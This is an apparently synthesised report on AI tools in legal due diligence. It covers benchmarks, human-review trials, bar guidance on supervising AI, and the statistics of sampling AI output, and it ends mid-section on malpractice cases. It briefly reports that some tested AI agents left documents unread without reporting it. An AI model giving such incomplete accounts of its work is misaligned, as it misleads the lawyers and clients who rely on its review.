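The benchmarks for legal agents leave out the manufacturer's problem by design. Grupen and colleagues describe each set of documents as a "closed-universe" containing what the work requires. Vals AI reports that when Harvey revised the private tasks, it removed 17 criteria that no system could have met and replaced a source document that did not match its task. A fair test needs such repairs, but in a real deal, a question that the files cannot answer is often what the lawyer most needs to find.

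Two tests do include missing documents. One is Tallam's benchmark, which has restricted folders. The other is by Colombo and colleagues at Equall, which sells software for checking ownership records. They tested AI systems on the data rooms of four start-ups, in which experienced lawyers had marked the defects. A system earned credit only if it identified both the right type of defect and the right evidence.

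An agent using GPT-5.1 and repeated searches scored an average F1 of 29%. It was fairly good at spotting terms that differed between two documents but did far worse on missing documents. Its overall score also fell from 55% to 28% as the data rooms grew. Equall's own system scored 85%. It first builds a timeline of every share issue, transfer and amendment, then checks the capitalization table against it.

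The test covered only four data rooms, the vendor that ran it included its own product, and models have improved since December 2025. But a plausible explanation for the gap is that a system that has already recorded everything in the data room can distinguish a missing document from a failed search. That advantage comes from how the system organises the documents, so a better model using the same search routine may not close the gap.

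The result applies only partly to contracts, because they rarely come with a list as complete as the capitalization table. Neither test measures whether a reviewer will ask for an amendment that another contract mentions. Hübers and colleagues had not yet built the functions they planned for matching amendments to their agreements and finding gaps in chains of ownership. There is therefore little independent evidence of how well vendors' gap detection works on contracts.

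### Lawyers who check the machine

The best recent experiment on people checking AI review of legal documents comes from debt collection. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) had 66 law students decide whether creditors' court files met seven legal requirements. The debtor has usually not responded in these cases, so the court's own check is the main safeguard. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work alone or with an AI assistant that recommended a decision on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. Each student reviewed 12 files of about 55 pages, with up to ten minutes per file.

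The assisted students judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9% less time. They gained most when they had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. On one such requirement, the balance of the debt, they made 62% fewer errors. Junior lawyers also search long files for particular facts in due diligence, so this gain should carry over to their work.

In the trial, the assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students working with it were about one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements and slightly less accurate on the other, but these differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Most of the improvement over unaided students therefore came from the assistant. The students were new to the work, and a check by an experienced lawyer might add more.

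The students showed some automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on some files they followed a wrong recommendation where unaided students had answered correctly. Worledge and colleagues had designed the assistant to limit this bias by quoting evidence, because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. A due diligence tool that links each answer to its source passage has the same advantage if the lawyer checking the answer opens the link.

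Missing proof was harder to detect. One requirement was that the file document each sale of the debt from one owner to the next. Six files failed it, and the students caught half of these failures both with the assistant and without it, though six is too few for a firm conclusion. The court did no better, granting all 92 requests for judgment that the researchers examined, including six whose files had defects that should have barred judgment. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on a case.

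The trial was easier for reviewers than a deal would be, for two reasons. California law specifies what each file must contain, so a missing document shows up as a requirement that the creditor has not met. The students also had to decide every requirement in every file, whatever the assistant recommended. Deal lawyers who look only at the exceptions, as in Harvey's schedule, have no such chance to correct the AI when it wrongly clears a contract.

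Other trials measure the quality of legal writing and analysis, which are further from document review. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* tested newer tools with upper-level law students on six tasks, and found that both an early reasoning model and a tool that retrieved legal sources significantly improved the quality of their work.

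How early a lawyer uses AI may matter too. Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, describes a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota with about 100 law students, some of whom used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and others only to edit the final text. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used it early did better later, even without AI. This is evidence against the fear that a lawyer who starts from an AI summary will never understand the deal. But the students worked from materials they had in front of them, and the trial did not test whether they would notice if any were missing.

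People's checking habits probably depend on which errors they have met. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. These habits were self-reported, and the survey cannot show that the experience caused them. If it did, lawyers will learn to look for invented content sooner than for missing amendments, because invented content is discovered much faster.

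## What do the professional rules require of a lawyer who delegates document review?

A lawyer who delegates document review must make sure the work is done competently and must supervise whoever does it. American conduct rules state these duties in general terms that predate AI, and they require reasonable care, not a perfect result. Bar associations have since explained how the duties apply to AI tools, though most of their advice concerns what the tool produces. California's guidance comes closest to addressing incomplete input, because it also expects lawyers to understand where the tool gets its data.

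### How a model rule becomes binding

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind nobody until a state's highest court adopts them, often with changes. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* describes how Colorado amended its rules to address AI. A subcommittee studied how AI affected each rule and sent recommendations to a standing committee, which proposed three changes to the state supreme court. The court approved them after a public comment period and a hearing.

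Colorado put all three changes in the introductory Scope section and in the comments to the competence rule. Comments help readers interpret a rule, but only the rule's text creates an obligation.

Ethics opinions carry even less weight. The ABA's ethics committee and the state bars write them to explain how existing rules apply to new situations. RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Florida's 2024 opinion on generative AI is advisory and cannot itself be the basis for disciplinary action. A disciplinary authority would have to show that the lawyer broke the underlying rule.

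### Competence, diligence and communication

Model Rule 1.1 requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation" that a client's matter reasonably needs. Under a comment to the rule, competent work includes inquiring into the facts and using the methods of competent practitioners, and complex transactions ordinarily call for more attention than simpler matters. A lawyer who reviews whatever the seller uploads without asking what else should be there has not finished inquiring into the facts.

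Under another comment, which the ABA amended in 2012, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. In due diligence, those risks include software inventing a clause or skipping a large file without recording an error.

Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence and promptness. Under its comments, lawyers should pursue a matter despite obstruction or inconvenience, though they need not press for every possible advantage. The buyer's lawyers should therefore follow up when the seller ignores a request for an important contract, but they don't have to chase every expired order form.

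Under Rule 1.4, a lawyer must explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and must reasonably consult the client about how to achieve its goals. A buyer deciding whether to sign would want to know that nobody had read 120 files. If the seller never replaces the scans, the lawyer is still not excused from telling the buyer, because the lawyer can do that without them.

### Supervising people

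Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to adopt measures that give reasonable assurance that everyone in the firm follows the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises a colleague must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the colleague follows them. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

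Under the Model Rules, conduct is reasonable if it is that of a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer, and authorities should judge it on the facts as they stood at the time. A supervisor can therefore make reasonable efforts and still miss a document. A supervisor is not automatically responsible for a junior lawyer's violation, but is responsible if they ordered or knowingly ratified the conduct, or if they learned of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and failed to act.

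If an associate in the manufacturer's deal ignores the log listing the 120 unreadable scans and the partner never hears of it, the partner's own compliance with the rules depends largely on whether the firm had a sensible procedure for handling such logs. If the partner learns about the scans before closing and does nothing, they may also be responsible for the associate's violation.

New York's rules place supervisory duties on law firms as well as individual lawyers. The degree of supervision required depends on circumstances such as the experience of the person supervised and the amount of work in the matter. A five-day review of 4,000 files would call for more supervision than a review of a single lease.

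In 2012, the ABA widened Rule 5.3 and changed its title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" (Meyers and Adler, 2026, *Who supervises the system?*). The comments now mention outside services, including a company that builds a document database, a scanning service and online storage. A lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that such services are compatible with the lawyer's duties, and should give the provider suitable directions. However, the rule's text still refers to the conduct of a "person".

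### From outsourcing to AI vendors

The ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008) covers outsourced work ranging from photocopying to foreign lawyers drafting American court papers. It allows outsourcing as long as the lawyer who delegates the work remains responsible for competent service to the client. That lawyer must choose people capable of the task and oversee the project adequately.

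The opinion suggested that a lawyer might check references, interview the principal lawyers on the project and ask an agency how it hires. If the documents are sensitive, the lawyer might also investigate the provider's computer network and waste disposal, or visit the premises. In a typical outsourcing arrangement, the client must give informed consent before the provider receives confidential information.

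Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's first on generative AI, extends these checks to AI tools. It tells managers to set clear policies on AI use and supervisors to make sure staff are trained in it. It also applies precautions from earlier outsourcing opinions to AI providers and tools, including references, security policies, hiring practices, confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest checks. Lawyers should also investigate a tool's reliability.

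Some of these checks are less useful when the reviewer is software. A vendor's security policy matters just as much, but its hiring practices are little help in predicting whether the software will skip a long loan agreement. The nearest equivalent to an interview is to ask which files the tool cannot process and whether it reports them. Relativity's help pages, for example, list the size limit above which its Assist tool ignores a document.

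Opinion 512's warning about data concerns training data, which can make a tool's results unreliable or incomplete if it is limited or outdated. A missing supply contract is a different problem, because even a perfectly trained model cannot review a contract it does not have. Even the opinion's example of testing a tool on a sample of contracts assumes that the lawyer has the contracts.

### Which rule reaches the software?

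Bar authorities agree that lawyers are responsible for work they delegate to AI, but disagree about which rule makes them responsible. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) treats AI as a nonlawyer assistant, to be supervised much as paralegals and law clerks are. *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy*, a law review article, similarly discusses AI systems and agents as "nonlawyer assistance" under Rule 5.3.

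The word "person" makes this reading awkward. CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI* lists the questions for a proposed opinion, including whether lawyers must supervise generative AI by the standard for nonlawyer assistants. In Opinion 24-1 (2024), The Florida Bar acknowledged that its version of the rule describes an assistant as a person, but found many of the same standards useful for AI. Lawyers should therefore have policies for the software and review its work where they would review a paralegal's.

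In California, by contrast, the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", according to a footnote in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guidance applies Rules 5.1 to 5.3 only to people. Under those rules, managers should adopt policies and train staff, and a junior lawyer must not use AI improperly just because a supervisor said to.

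The choice of rule affects what a lawyer has to examine. Rule 5.3 concerns whether the assistant's conduct was compatible with the lawyer's duties. If a paralegal carefully reviews forty boxes of contracts but the lawyer forgot to send the forty-first, the paralegal did nothing wrong. The fault lies in the lawyer's preparation, which is a matter of competence under Rule 1.1. The same reasoning applies to software that correctly reads 3,880 files from an incomplete set.

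The duty of competence is therefore a better basis than Rule 5.3 for supervising an AI review whose input may be incomplete. It covers the request list, how files are loaded and what the tool is asked, all of which the lawyer controls. It also applies when a firm runs an AI model on its own computers and has no outside vendor to supervise. Rule 5.3 remains useful for gaps caused by things a vendor controls, such as file limits and poor error reporting, because the lawyer has hired the vendor.

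Comparing AI to a junior colleague can also mislead, because an associate might point out a missing amendment unprompted and an AI tool might not. The Alabama State Bar says that lawyers should review an AI draft as they would a first-year associate's, which is sensible advice for a draft but may not be enough when documents are missing.

Meyers and Adler, who hold senior positions at the law firm Akerman, doubt that either model fits agents. They argue that the profession designed supervision for people and tools with a limited function, and that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions". In document review, one such decision is which files to open, and the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often left some unread without reporting it.

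California's competence rule prohibits only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, whereas Model Rule 1.1 has no such threshold. One careless omission might therefore not lead to discipline in California, although the client could still sue. A lawyer who routinely ignored logs of unread files would be at greater risk of discipline.

The same question of wording arises in England and Wales, where the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors. Under rule 3.5 of its code for individual solicitors, those who supervise or manage "others" providing legal services remain accountable for the work and must supervise it effectively. "Others" most naturally means people, but rule 3.2 separately requires a competent service, so a solicitor cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that rule 3.5 does not cover software.

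In *AI and due diligence*, a guest post for Legal Futures, Dimitrova argues that delegating document review to AI is no different in principle from delegating it to a trainee. The post criticises the SRA for leaving firms to decide whether to check every line or only a sample, and reports that some firms use two human reviewers while others rely entirely on the vendor's testing. Dimitrova wants a short note setting minimum expectations for verifying AI's due diligence output. Such a note would help with misread clauses, but to prevent the manufacturer's problem it would also need to cover the documents supplied.

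### Do the 2026 documents look beyond the output?

Four American state bars produced or considered guidance on these questions in 2026. California and Alabama published theirs in the spring. The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. Florida's proposed opinion on AI agents is awaiting a committee vote, according to Robert's *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (2026). The table compares the four with Opinion 512 and the English rule.

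| Document | Status | What it asks lawyers to check or control | Does it cover inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Advisory | The vendor, the tool's reliability and its output | Training data, but not whether the client's documents are complete |
| State Bar of California | Guidance on existing rules | The tool's limits, retrieval and output | Data sources, but no explicit completeness check |
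| Alabama State Bar | Guidance on existing rules | Output against sources, and agents' activity logs | Prompts, but not whether the documents are complete |
| New York State Bar Association | Guidance on existing rules | AI-assisted work, vendors, automated systems and agents | No guideline's title mentions data sources or completeness |
| Florida's proposed opinion | Awaiting votes | Which tasks agents may do, and notice to clients | An agent's broad access to information, as a source of risk |
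| SRA rule 3.5 | Binding | Work done through others | No mention |

California's guidance says that competence takes more than detecting invented results. Before using a system, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of its capabilities, data sources and limitations. The guidance also says a competent lawyer should understand "retrieval mechanisms, and common failure modes," and warns that outputs may be incomplete. A lawyer who followed this advice would learn that a search-based tool passes only some passages to the model, and would have reason to ask what the tool left out.

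Even so, the guidance includes no advice to compare the files a system read with the files that should exist. It mentions data sources for agents alongside warnings about errors and ethical violations, and elsewhere covers the risk that an agent may have access to too much confidential information. In due diligence, too little access can be just as harmful. A lawyer who follows the confidentiality advice by restricting an agent to certain folders can create a gap in the review.

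The most useful general principle in the California guidance is that more autonomous systems need more oversight. The guidance also tells lawyers to reassess a system periodically, including before they give it a new kind of task. A firm that has tested a tool on leases would need to reassess it before using it on supply contracts with long chains of amendments.

Alabama's document is more practical. It recommends that lawyers check the tool's output by comparing factual summaries with the underlying sources. It also recommends recording which tool they used, when, what they instructed it to do, what it produced and how they verified the result. That record doesn't include a list of the files the tool read, so a lawyer in the manufacturer's deal could record everything recommended and still have no note of the 120 unread scans. The document's 11-item checklist covers prompts, confidentiality,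 citations and client communications, but not missing documents.

Alabama gives better guidance on agents. It asks firms to define in writing what an agent may do on its own, put a human checkpoint before any action, and regularly audit activity logs. The logs are meant to help lawyers find errors and unauthorised actions, but a log of opened files also shows which files an agent never opened. Alabama also reproduces a proposed set of commandments for legal agents, including one that would require an agent to disclose every source it relied on. Comparing those sources with the data room's index would show which files the agent did not use.

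New York's guidelines treat verification, supervision and agents separately. Guideline 3A covers "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work". Guideline 9D puts nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems under one heading, which supports the view that the duty to supervise extends to software. Guideline 9E covers agents authorised to act. The titles don't make clear whether verifying the work includes checking that the documents were complete. According to *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026), the association says it aims to prevent unauthorised legal practice, keep legal decisions in human hands and reduce bias.

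Robert reports that, under Florida's proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do work that needs a lawyer's own judgment. Lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording them. The committee is due to vote in the week of 7 December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. None of the points Robert describes concerns an agent that reads too few documents.

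Florida's binding rule on AI is narrower still. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* explains that a lawyer who signs a court pleading represents that they have verified its legal authorities, including those produced by AI. The rule does not cover a due diligence memorandum, because the memorandum is not a pleading and the clauses it reports are not legal authorities.

This emphasis on outputs is understandable given the publicity about invented cases, and Alabama's document opens with one. The wording may still change. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports a proposal to add AI standards to the Model Rules, and California's bar has drafted AI amendments to its own rules.

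### The manufacturer's deal under the rules

The general rules already require a lawyer to do more than check the output, because the duties of thoroughness and preparation apply to the whole review. How much more depends on what a reasonable lawyer could have noticed.

The 120 unreadable scans are the easiest case. Comparing the number of files loaded with the number read would have shown that some were missed. A lawyer who ignored the discrepancy would struggle to show competent preparation. The lawyer could have had someone read the scans, asked the seller for better copies or, if time ran out, told the buyer that the review did not cover them.

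The missing third amendment is a harder case. The lawyers checked every passage the report cited, as most of the guidance would advise, and found no error. But the supply contract was the company's most important, and its fourth amendment mentioned the third. A disciplinary authority could reasonably conclude that a competent lawyer would have read that contract and its amendments in full, whatever the software reported. The lawyers could answer that reading by exception had become a normal method among competent deal teams. The comment to Rule 1.1 makes that argument relevant, but it also says that the stakes affect how much attention a matter needs, and this business depended on one supplier.

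If the fourth amendment had not mentioned the third, and the seller had confirmed in writing that it had supplied every amendment, the lawyers would probably have met their duty despite missing the clause. Under the rules, a lawyer does not have to guarantee the seller's honesty or record-keeping, but should still ask whether any amendments are missing.

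## Must a lawyer check everything the AI reviewed, or is a tested sample enough?

The manufacturer's lawyers opened every passage the AI cited, but they did not reread the contracts in which it had found nothing. Legal authorities disagree about whether lawyers must reread such contracts. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to rely on a tool they have tested on a sample of contracts. California's bar proposed in March 2026 that lawyers verify whatever a tool produces, then softened the proposal in June. The amount of review that competence requires is still an open question, as *Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum* (Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares, 2025) called it.

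A well-drawn sample can justify leaving routine contracts unread, but it needs to be larger than most lawyers would guess. Neither sampling nor rechecking everything will reveal a document that the software never received.

### The ABA's answer

Opinion 512 makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. In an example close to due diligence, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has first read a smaller set and found the tool's summaries of that set accurate.

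Partners supervise people in much the same way. A partner who has checked an associate's first twenty summaries against the contracts and found them accurate will probably not check the next two hundred, and a client has little reason to pay the partner to redo accurate work.

Under the opinion, tools designed for legal practice, or used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, also "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The Mississippi Bar copied this passage into its Ethics Opinion 267 and advised lawyers to "trust but verify".

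National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) criticizes both opinions. It mainly argues that a lawyer's past experience is a poor guide because vendors keep changing their tools, as the ABA acknowledges elsewhere in Opinion 512. The article also notes that the opinion cites a Stanford study in which legal research products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products are at least two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current tools, but they are a reason not to assume a product is reliable because its vendor built it for lawyers.

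Experience with a tool is an even weaker guide to its reliability in due diligence than in legal research, because missed clauses take so long to surface. If a lawyer has used a tool on thirty deals and never heard of a missed clause, the tool may be excellent, or it may have missed clauses that no one has noticed yet. Recorded test results from those deals would be much better evidence.

Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) proposes a more useful distinction than "built for law", between tools that answer from retrieved documents and link to them and tools that rely only on what the model learned in training. Midpage, which sells legal research software, cites *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the trial with upper-level law students, in which the retrieval tool produced substantially fewer invented citations than a reasoning model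 without retrieval. Links make it quick to check a clause the tool reports, but they don't help a lawyer find one it missed.

### California's answer and its revision

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court, through Navarrete's *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), directed the State Bar to consider moving its advice on generative AI into the comments to the professional conduct rules, and to consider AI agents as well. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the first draft, which the bar's ethics committee approved on 13 March 2026.

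A proposed comment to Rule 1.1 would have required lawyers using any technology to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawSites (2026), a blog on legal technology, noted that the draft made no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters.

The committee had a reason to be strict. The bar's 2026 guidance, presented in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), warns that generative AI encourages trust because it sounds confident and imitates human replies well. If lawyers can choose when to check, they may check less when the answers are fluent.

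On 12 June the committee replaced that wording. The revised comment calls for lawyers to apply professional judgment to "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. An express duty to verify remains only for legal authorities, such as cases and statutes, that a lawyer cites to a client or another party. The duty of candour covers citations to courts. A contract summary in a due diligence memorandum is not a legal authority, so the revision would let a lawyer judge how much of it to check. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the change as broadening the competence requirements, which is also fair because the March draft had not mentioned inputs.

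The State Bar of California attributes the changes to public comments but does not identify which ones persuaded the committee. Midpage's comment only partly explains the changes. It dealt mainly with a separate rule on candour to courts, which the committee then left unchanged. But Midpage also read Opinion 512 as making the depth of verification depend on the tool and the task, and the March draft did not allow for that variation.

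The draft's breadth may have been the bigger problem. It applied to all technology, so it would have covered predictive coding, the software litigators use to sort documents by relevance. Lawyers who use it deliberately leave most of the rejected documents unread.

The second comment period closed on 6 August. On 30 September the governor signed a statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). It requires lawyers who use generative AI to take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its outputs and correct any errors. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must also personally verify every citation in it. Like the June draft, the statute requires item-by-item checking only for citations. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California statutes signed this year will.

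The State Bar of California has also reopened its proposed AI amendments for comment until 12 January 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page, so the June wording is not final. The Supreme Court would then have to adopt any change to the rules. The nonbinding guidance that the bar's board approved in May still advises lawyers to review, verify and correct the AI outputs they use, which is closer to the March draft than to the June one.

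### Between the two answers

Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, accepts the June draft's premise but objects to the words "all aspects". Taken literally, they could require a lawyer to reconstruct hidden computations that no lawyer can inspect. But a lawyer who took them to mean only the final output would check too little when an AI agent had chosen which documents to open.

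Morris, a California lawyer, would limit the duty to the material aspects of a tool's use and match the amount of review to the risk. The amount would depend on factors such as the importance of the task, the tool's autonomy, how easily its sources can be traced and the consequences of an error. On this view, neither "verify every word" nor "review only the final output" works as a general rule.

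Under a standard like this, lawyers reviewing the manufacturer's contracts would read the main supply contract and its amendments in full, because the business depends on them, and rely on a tested tool for hundreds of small purchase orders. The standard would also leave much open to dispute afterwards. A disciplinary authority would judge the lawyer's estimate of risk knowing which contract had caused the loss, even though the rules require it to consider the facts as they stood at the time.

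### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the files the AI read include 2,000 contracts. The lawyers read 50 of them, chosen at random, and find no error in the AI's account. If the tool were wrong on 6% of all the contracts, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The lawyers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 6%, or about 120 contracts.

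The same calculation gives a general rule. If the tool makes errors in a share *p* of the contracts, a random sample of *n* contracts contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Unless the sample is very small, this probability is 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. The table applies the rule to the 2,000 contracts, assuming a lawyer takes half an hour to read each one.

| Contracts read, all without error | Highest plausible error rate | Contracts that could still be wrong | Reading time |
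|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 120 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 60 | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 150 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 | 300 hours |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. They rise quickly if the sample contains errors, and a single error among the 50 would raise the limit to about 9%. Opinion 512 calls only for the lawyer to find the summaries accurate, and gives no sample size or acceptable error rate.

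The rule also requires the lawyers to choose the sample at random. The first 50 contracts in the seller's folders may be the tidiest, or all based on one template. A lawyer who picks contracts that look typical will tend to avoid the bad scans and heavily amended agreements, where errors are most likely.

A test result applies only to the kinds of documents tested. Testing a tool on fifty clean confidentiality agreements shows almost nothing about how it will handle supply contracts with four amendments. The tool must also stay the same between the test and the real review. National Law Review lists the model, the search component, the document parser, the prompt and the vendor's settings as things that may change. According to the article, testing on a subset can support a first-pass review if the test is recent, specific to the matter and matched to the risk.

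Lawyers can meet most of these conditions by reversing the order in Opinion 512's example, running the whole review first and then drawing the sample from the finished results. The test then covers the deal's own documents and the version of the tool that reviewed them. Contracts that the seller uploads later need their own sample. Lawyers should also read each sampled contract before looking at the AI's answer, because people tend to accept an answer they have already seen.

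Rare clauses are harder to test with a random sample. If 40 of the 2,000 contracts contain a change-of-control clause, a random sample of 50 will contain one such contract on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A clean result from a sample with none would show only that the tool did not invent the clause in those 50 contracts, not whether it can find the clause where it exists. To test that, the lawyers need contracts that they already know contain the clause, perhaps from an earlier deal. Such contracts are less like the ones under review, so the results are a less reliable guide to how the tool performs on the current documents.

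### What checking everything would cost

The March draft would have required lawyers to verify the AI's outputs, but not to reread the documents. Verifying the clauses the AI reports takes less time than rereading. If it finds 40 change-of-control clauses, a lawyer can check all 40 passages in about two hours, at three minutes each.

The other 1,960 answers are "none found". These are also outputs, and the lawyer uses them to decide which contracts to leave unread. The lawyer can verify one independently only by reading the contract. Reading all 1,960 at half an hour each would take 980 hours, or two and a half weeks for ten lawyers working full-time. The buyer would then be paying for a full manual review as well as the software.

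Sampling the "none found" answers is much cheaper, and litigators use a version of it called an elusion test, but it is less reassuring than the error rate suggests. Suppose the lawyers read 300 of these contracts and find no missed clause. The missed share is then probably below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 20 contracts with a missed clause. At that limit, the AI would have found 40 of almost 60 change-of-control clauses. A buyer might accept that risk for routine contracts. But reading all ten contracts that bring in most of the revenue would take only about five hours, so there would be no reason to sample them.

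A complete recheck is also only as good as the people doing it. In the debt-collection trial by Worledge and colleagues, law students who checked an AI assistant's recommendations were at most slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Each student had only a few files, so the trial did not test how carefully people read the five-hundredth contract. The court that handled the real cases granted even the defective requests that the researchers found, which suggests that a compulsory check can become a formality.

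A rule that required lawyers to verify every answer could lead tired associates on a deal team to tick off 1,960 rows without much thought. Conley (2025) argues that verification takes legal reasoning and judgment as well as a search for hallucinations. Lawyers can apply more of both if they read 200 well-chosen contracts than if they skim 2,000.

### Documents outside both checks

Whether lawyers sample the AI's results or recheck all of them, they work from a list of only the files the AI read. In the manufacturer's deal, that list has 3,880 entries, and even a perfect recheck of every one would reveal nothing about the 120 unreadable scans or the third amendment. The 3/*n* rule does not help either, because it applies only to the contracts from which the lawyers drew the sample.

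The lawyers could instead draw the sample from the data room's index. Of the 4,000 files, 120 (3%) are unreadable scans, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 78% of the time. Comparing the number of files loaded with the number read would still be a quicker way to find all 120. But the third amendment is not on the index, so no sample drawn from the index could include it.

Reading everything does have one advantage, because the lawyer would see the fourth amendment and its reference to the third. A random sample of 50 from 2,000 contracts has only a 2.5% chance of including the fourth amendment.

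California's statute does little about missing documents. It requires lawyers to verify the accuracy of outputs, and "none found" was accurate for the files the AI read, though the statute also preserves the general duty of competence and diligence. The June draft could do more if "inputs" includes the set of documents, because a lawyer would then have to judge whether that set was complete. If the word covers only prompts and confidential information typed into a tool, the draft adds nothing for the manufacturer's buyer.

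Morris recognises that accurate text may omit a decisive record or rest on incomplete sources. However, the proposed limit to "material" inputs would be hard to apply to files that nobody has read. The lawyers could tell that the missing amendment mattered because it belonged to the main supply contract, but they could not know whether the 120 scans were material until somebody opened them.

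## When have lawyers been held responsible for delegated or incomplete review?

A buyer that loses a supplier because its lawyers never saw an amendment usually gets no compensation from a disciplinary hearing. To recover the loss, it has to sue the lawyers for malpractice, and a court decides whether they were negligent. Few published decisions concern document review for a deal. In the closest ones, judges blamed professionals who accepted someone's word when they could have checked the records. The best-known lawsuit over delegated document review appears to have produced no ruling on how closely lawyers must supervise it, and the same question is still open for AI.

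### Duty, breach, causation and loss

*Establishing Causation Forum*, an article for lawyers who handle malpractice claims, lists the four elements of a claim as duty, breach, causation and damages. In the manufacturer's deal, duty is easy to establish because the buyer was the law firm's client. To prove breach, the buyer would usually call another deal lawyer as an expert witness on what competent lawyers would have done. The buyer would then have to prove that the breach caused a loss and how large the loss was.

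Proof that the lawyers broke a conduct rule would not settle these questions. The American Bar Association states in the Scope section of its Model Rules that a violation should not by itself give anyone a right to sue or create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty. Disciplinary authorities enforce the rules to protect the public, and the association worried that opposing parties would misuse them in lawsuits. It still accepts that a violation may be evidence of breach, so the buyer's expert could cite the duty of thoroughness when explaining what competent lawyers do.

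If the 120 unreadable scans in the manufacturer's data room turned out to be old canteen menus, a disciplinary authority could still criticise the lawyers who ignored them, but the buyer would have no malpractice claim because ignoring them would have caused it no loss.

### What the client would have done

Causation is often the hardest element to prove after a deal, as the California Supreme Court's *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) illustrates. Michael Viner and Deborah Raffin Viner, who had founded the audiobook company Dove Audio, agreed in 1997 to sell much of their stock and leave. Their lawyer led them to believe that the contracts contained several protections that were missing, including release from a noncompetition clause if Dove stopped paying them. A jury found the lawyer and his firm liable on all seven claims and awarded about $13.3 million, which the Court of Appeal reduced to about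 $8.1 million.

The Viners had never tried to prove that the purchaser would have agreed to better terms. The Court of Appeal excused them, partly because a negotiation can end in an almost unlimited number of ways. The Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back. It held that a client must show that, without the lawyer's negligence, it would more likely than not have done better, either by getting a better deal or by refusing the deal.

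The client can rely on circumstantial evidence and does not need the other side to admit that it would have accepted different terms. But the court would not relax the test further, quoting a law professor's warning that judges should be cautious about making lawyers "guarantors of their clients' faulty business judgment". *Viner* binds only California's courts, but courts in other American states generally ask the same question.

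The buyer of the manufacturer would therefore need evidence of how it behaved when it knew about a risk. Emails showing that it had insisted on waivers from two smaller suppliers would help, as would evidence that the main supplier had granted waivers to other customers. If the buyer's directors had written that they would close the deal whatever the lawyers found, the claim would probably fail.

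Causation is harder to prove when a document is missing than when it was misread. If an AI review misses a clause in a contract it covered, the buyer can show that an attentive reader would have found it. If the lawyers never asked for an amendment to the contract, the buyer must also show that asking would have produced it, since the seller might have lost its copy or replied that no such amendment existed. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the seller would have supplied the amendment, and a 60% chance that the buyer, having read the clause, would have done better. The chance of both is 45%, below the "more likely than not" threshold. Courts rarely multiply probabilities in this way, but the law firm would dispute each step.

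### J-M Manufacturing v. McDermott Will & Emery

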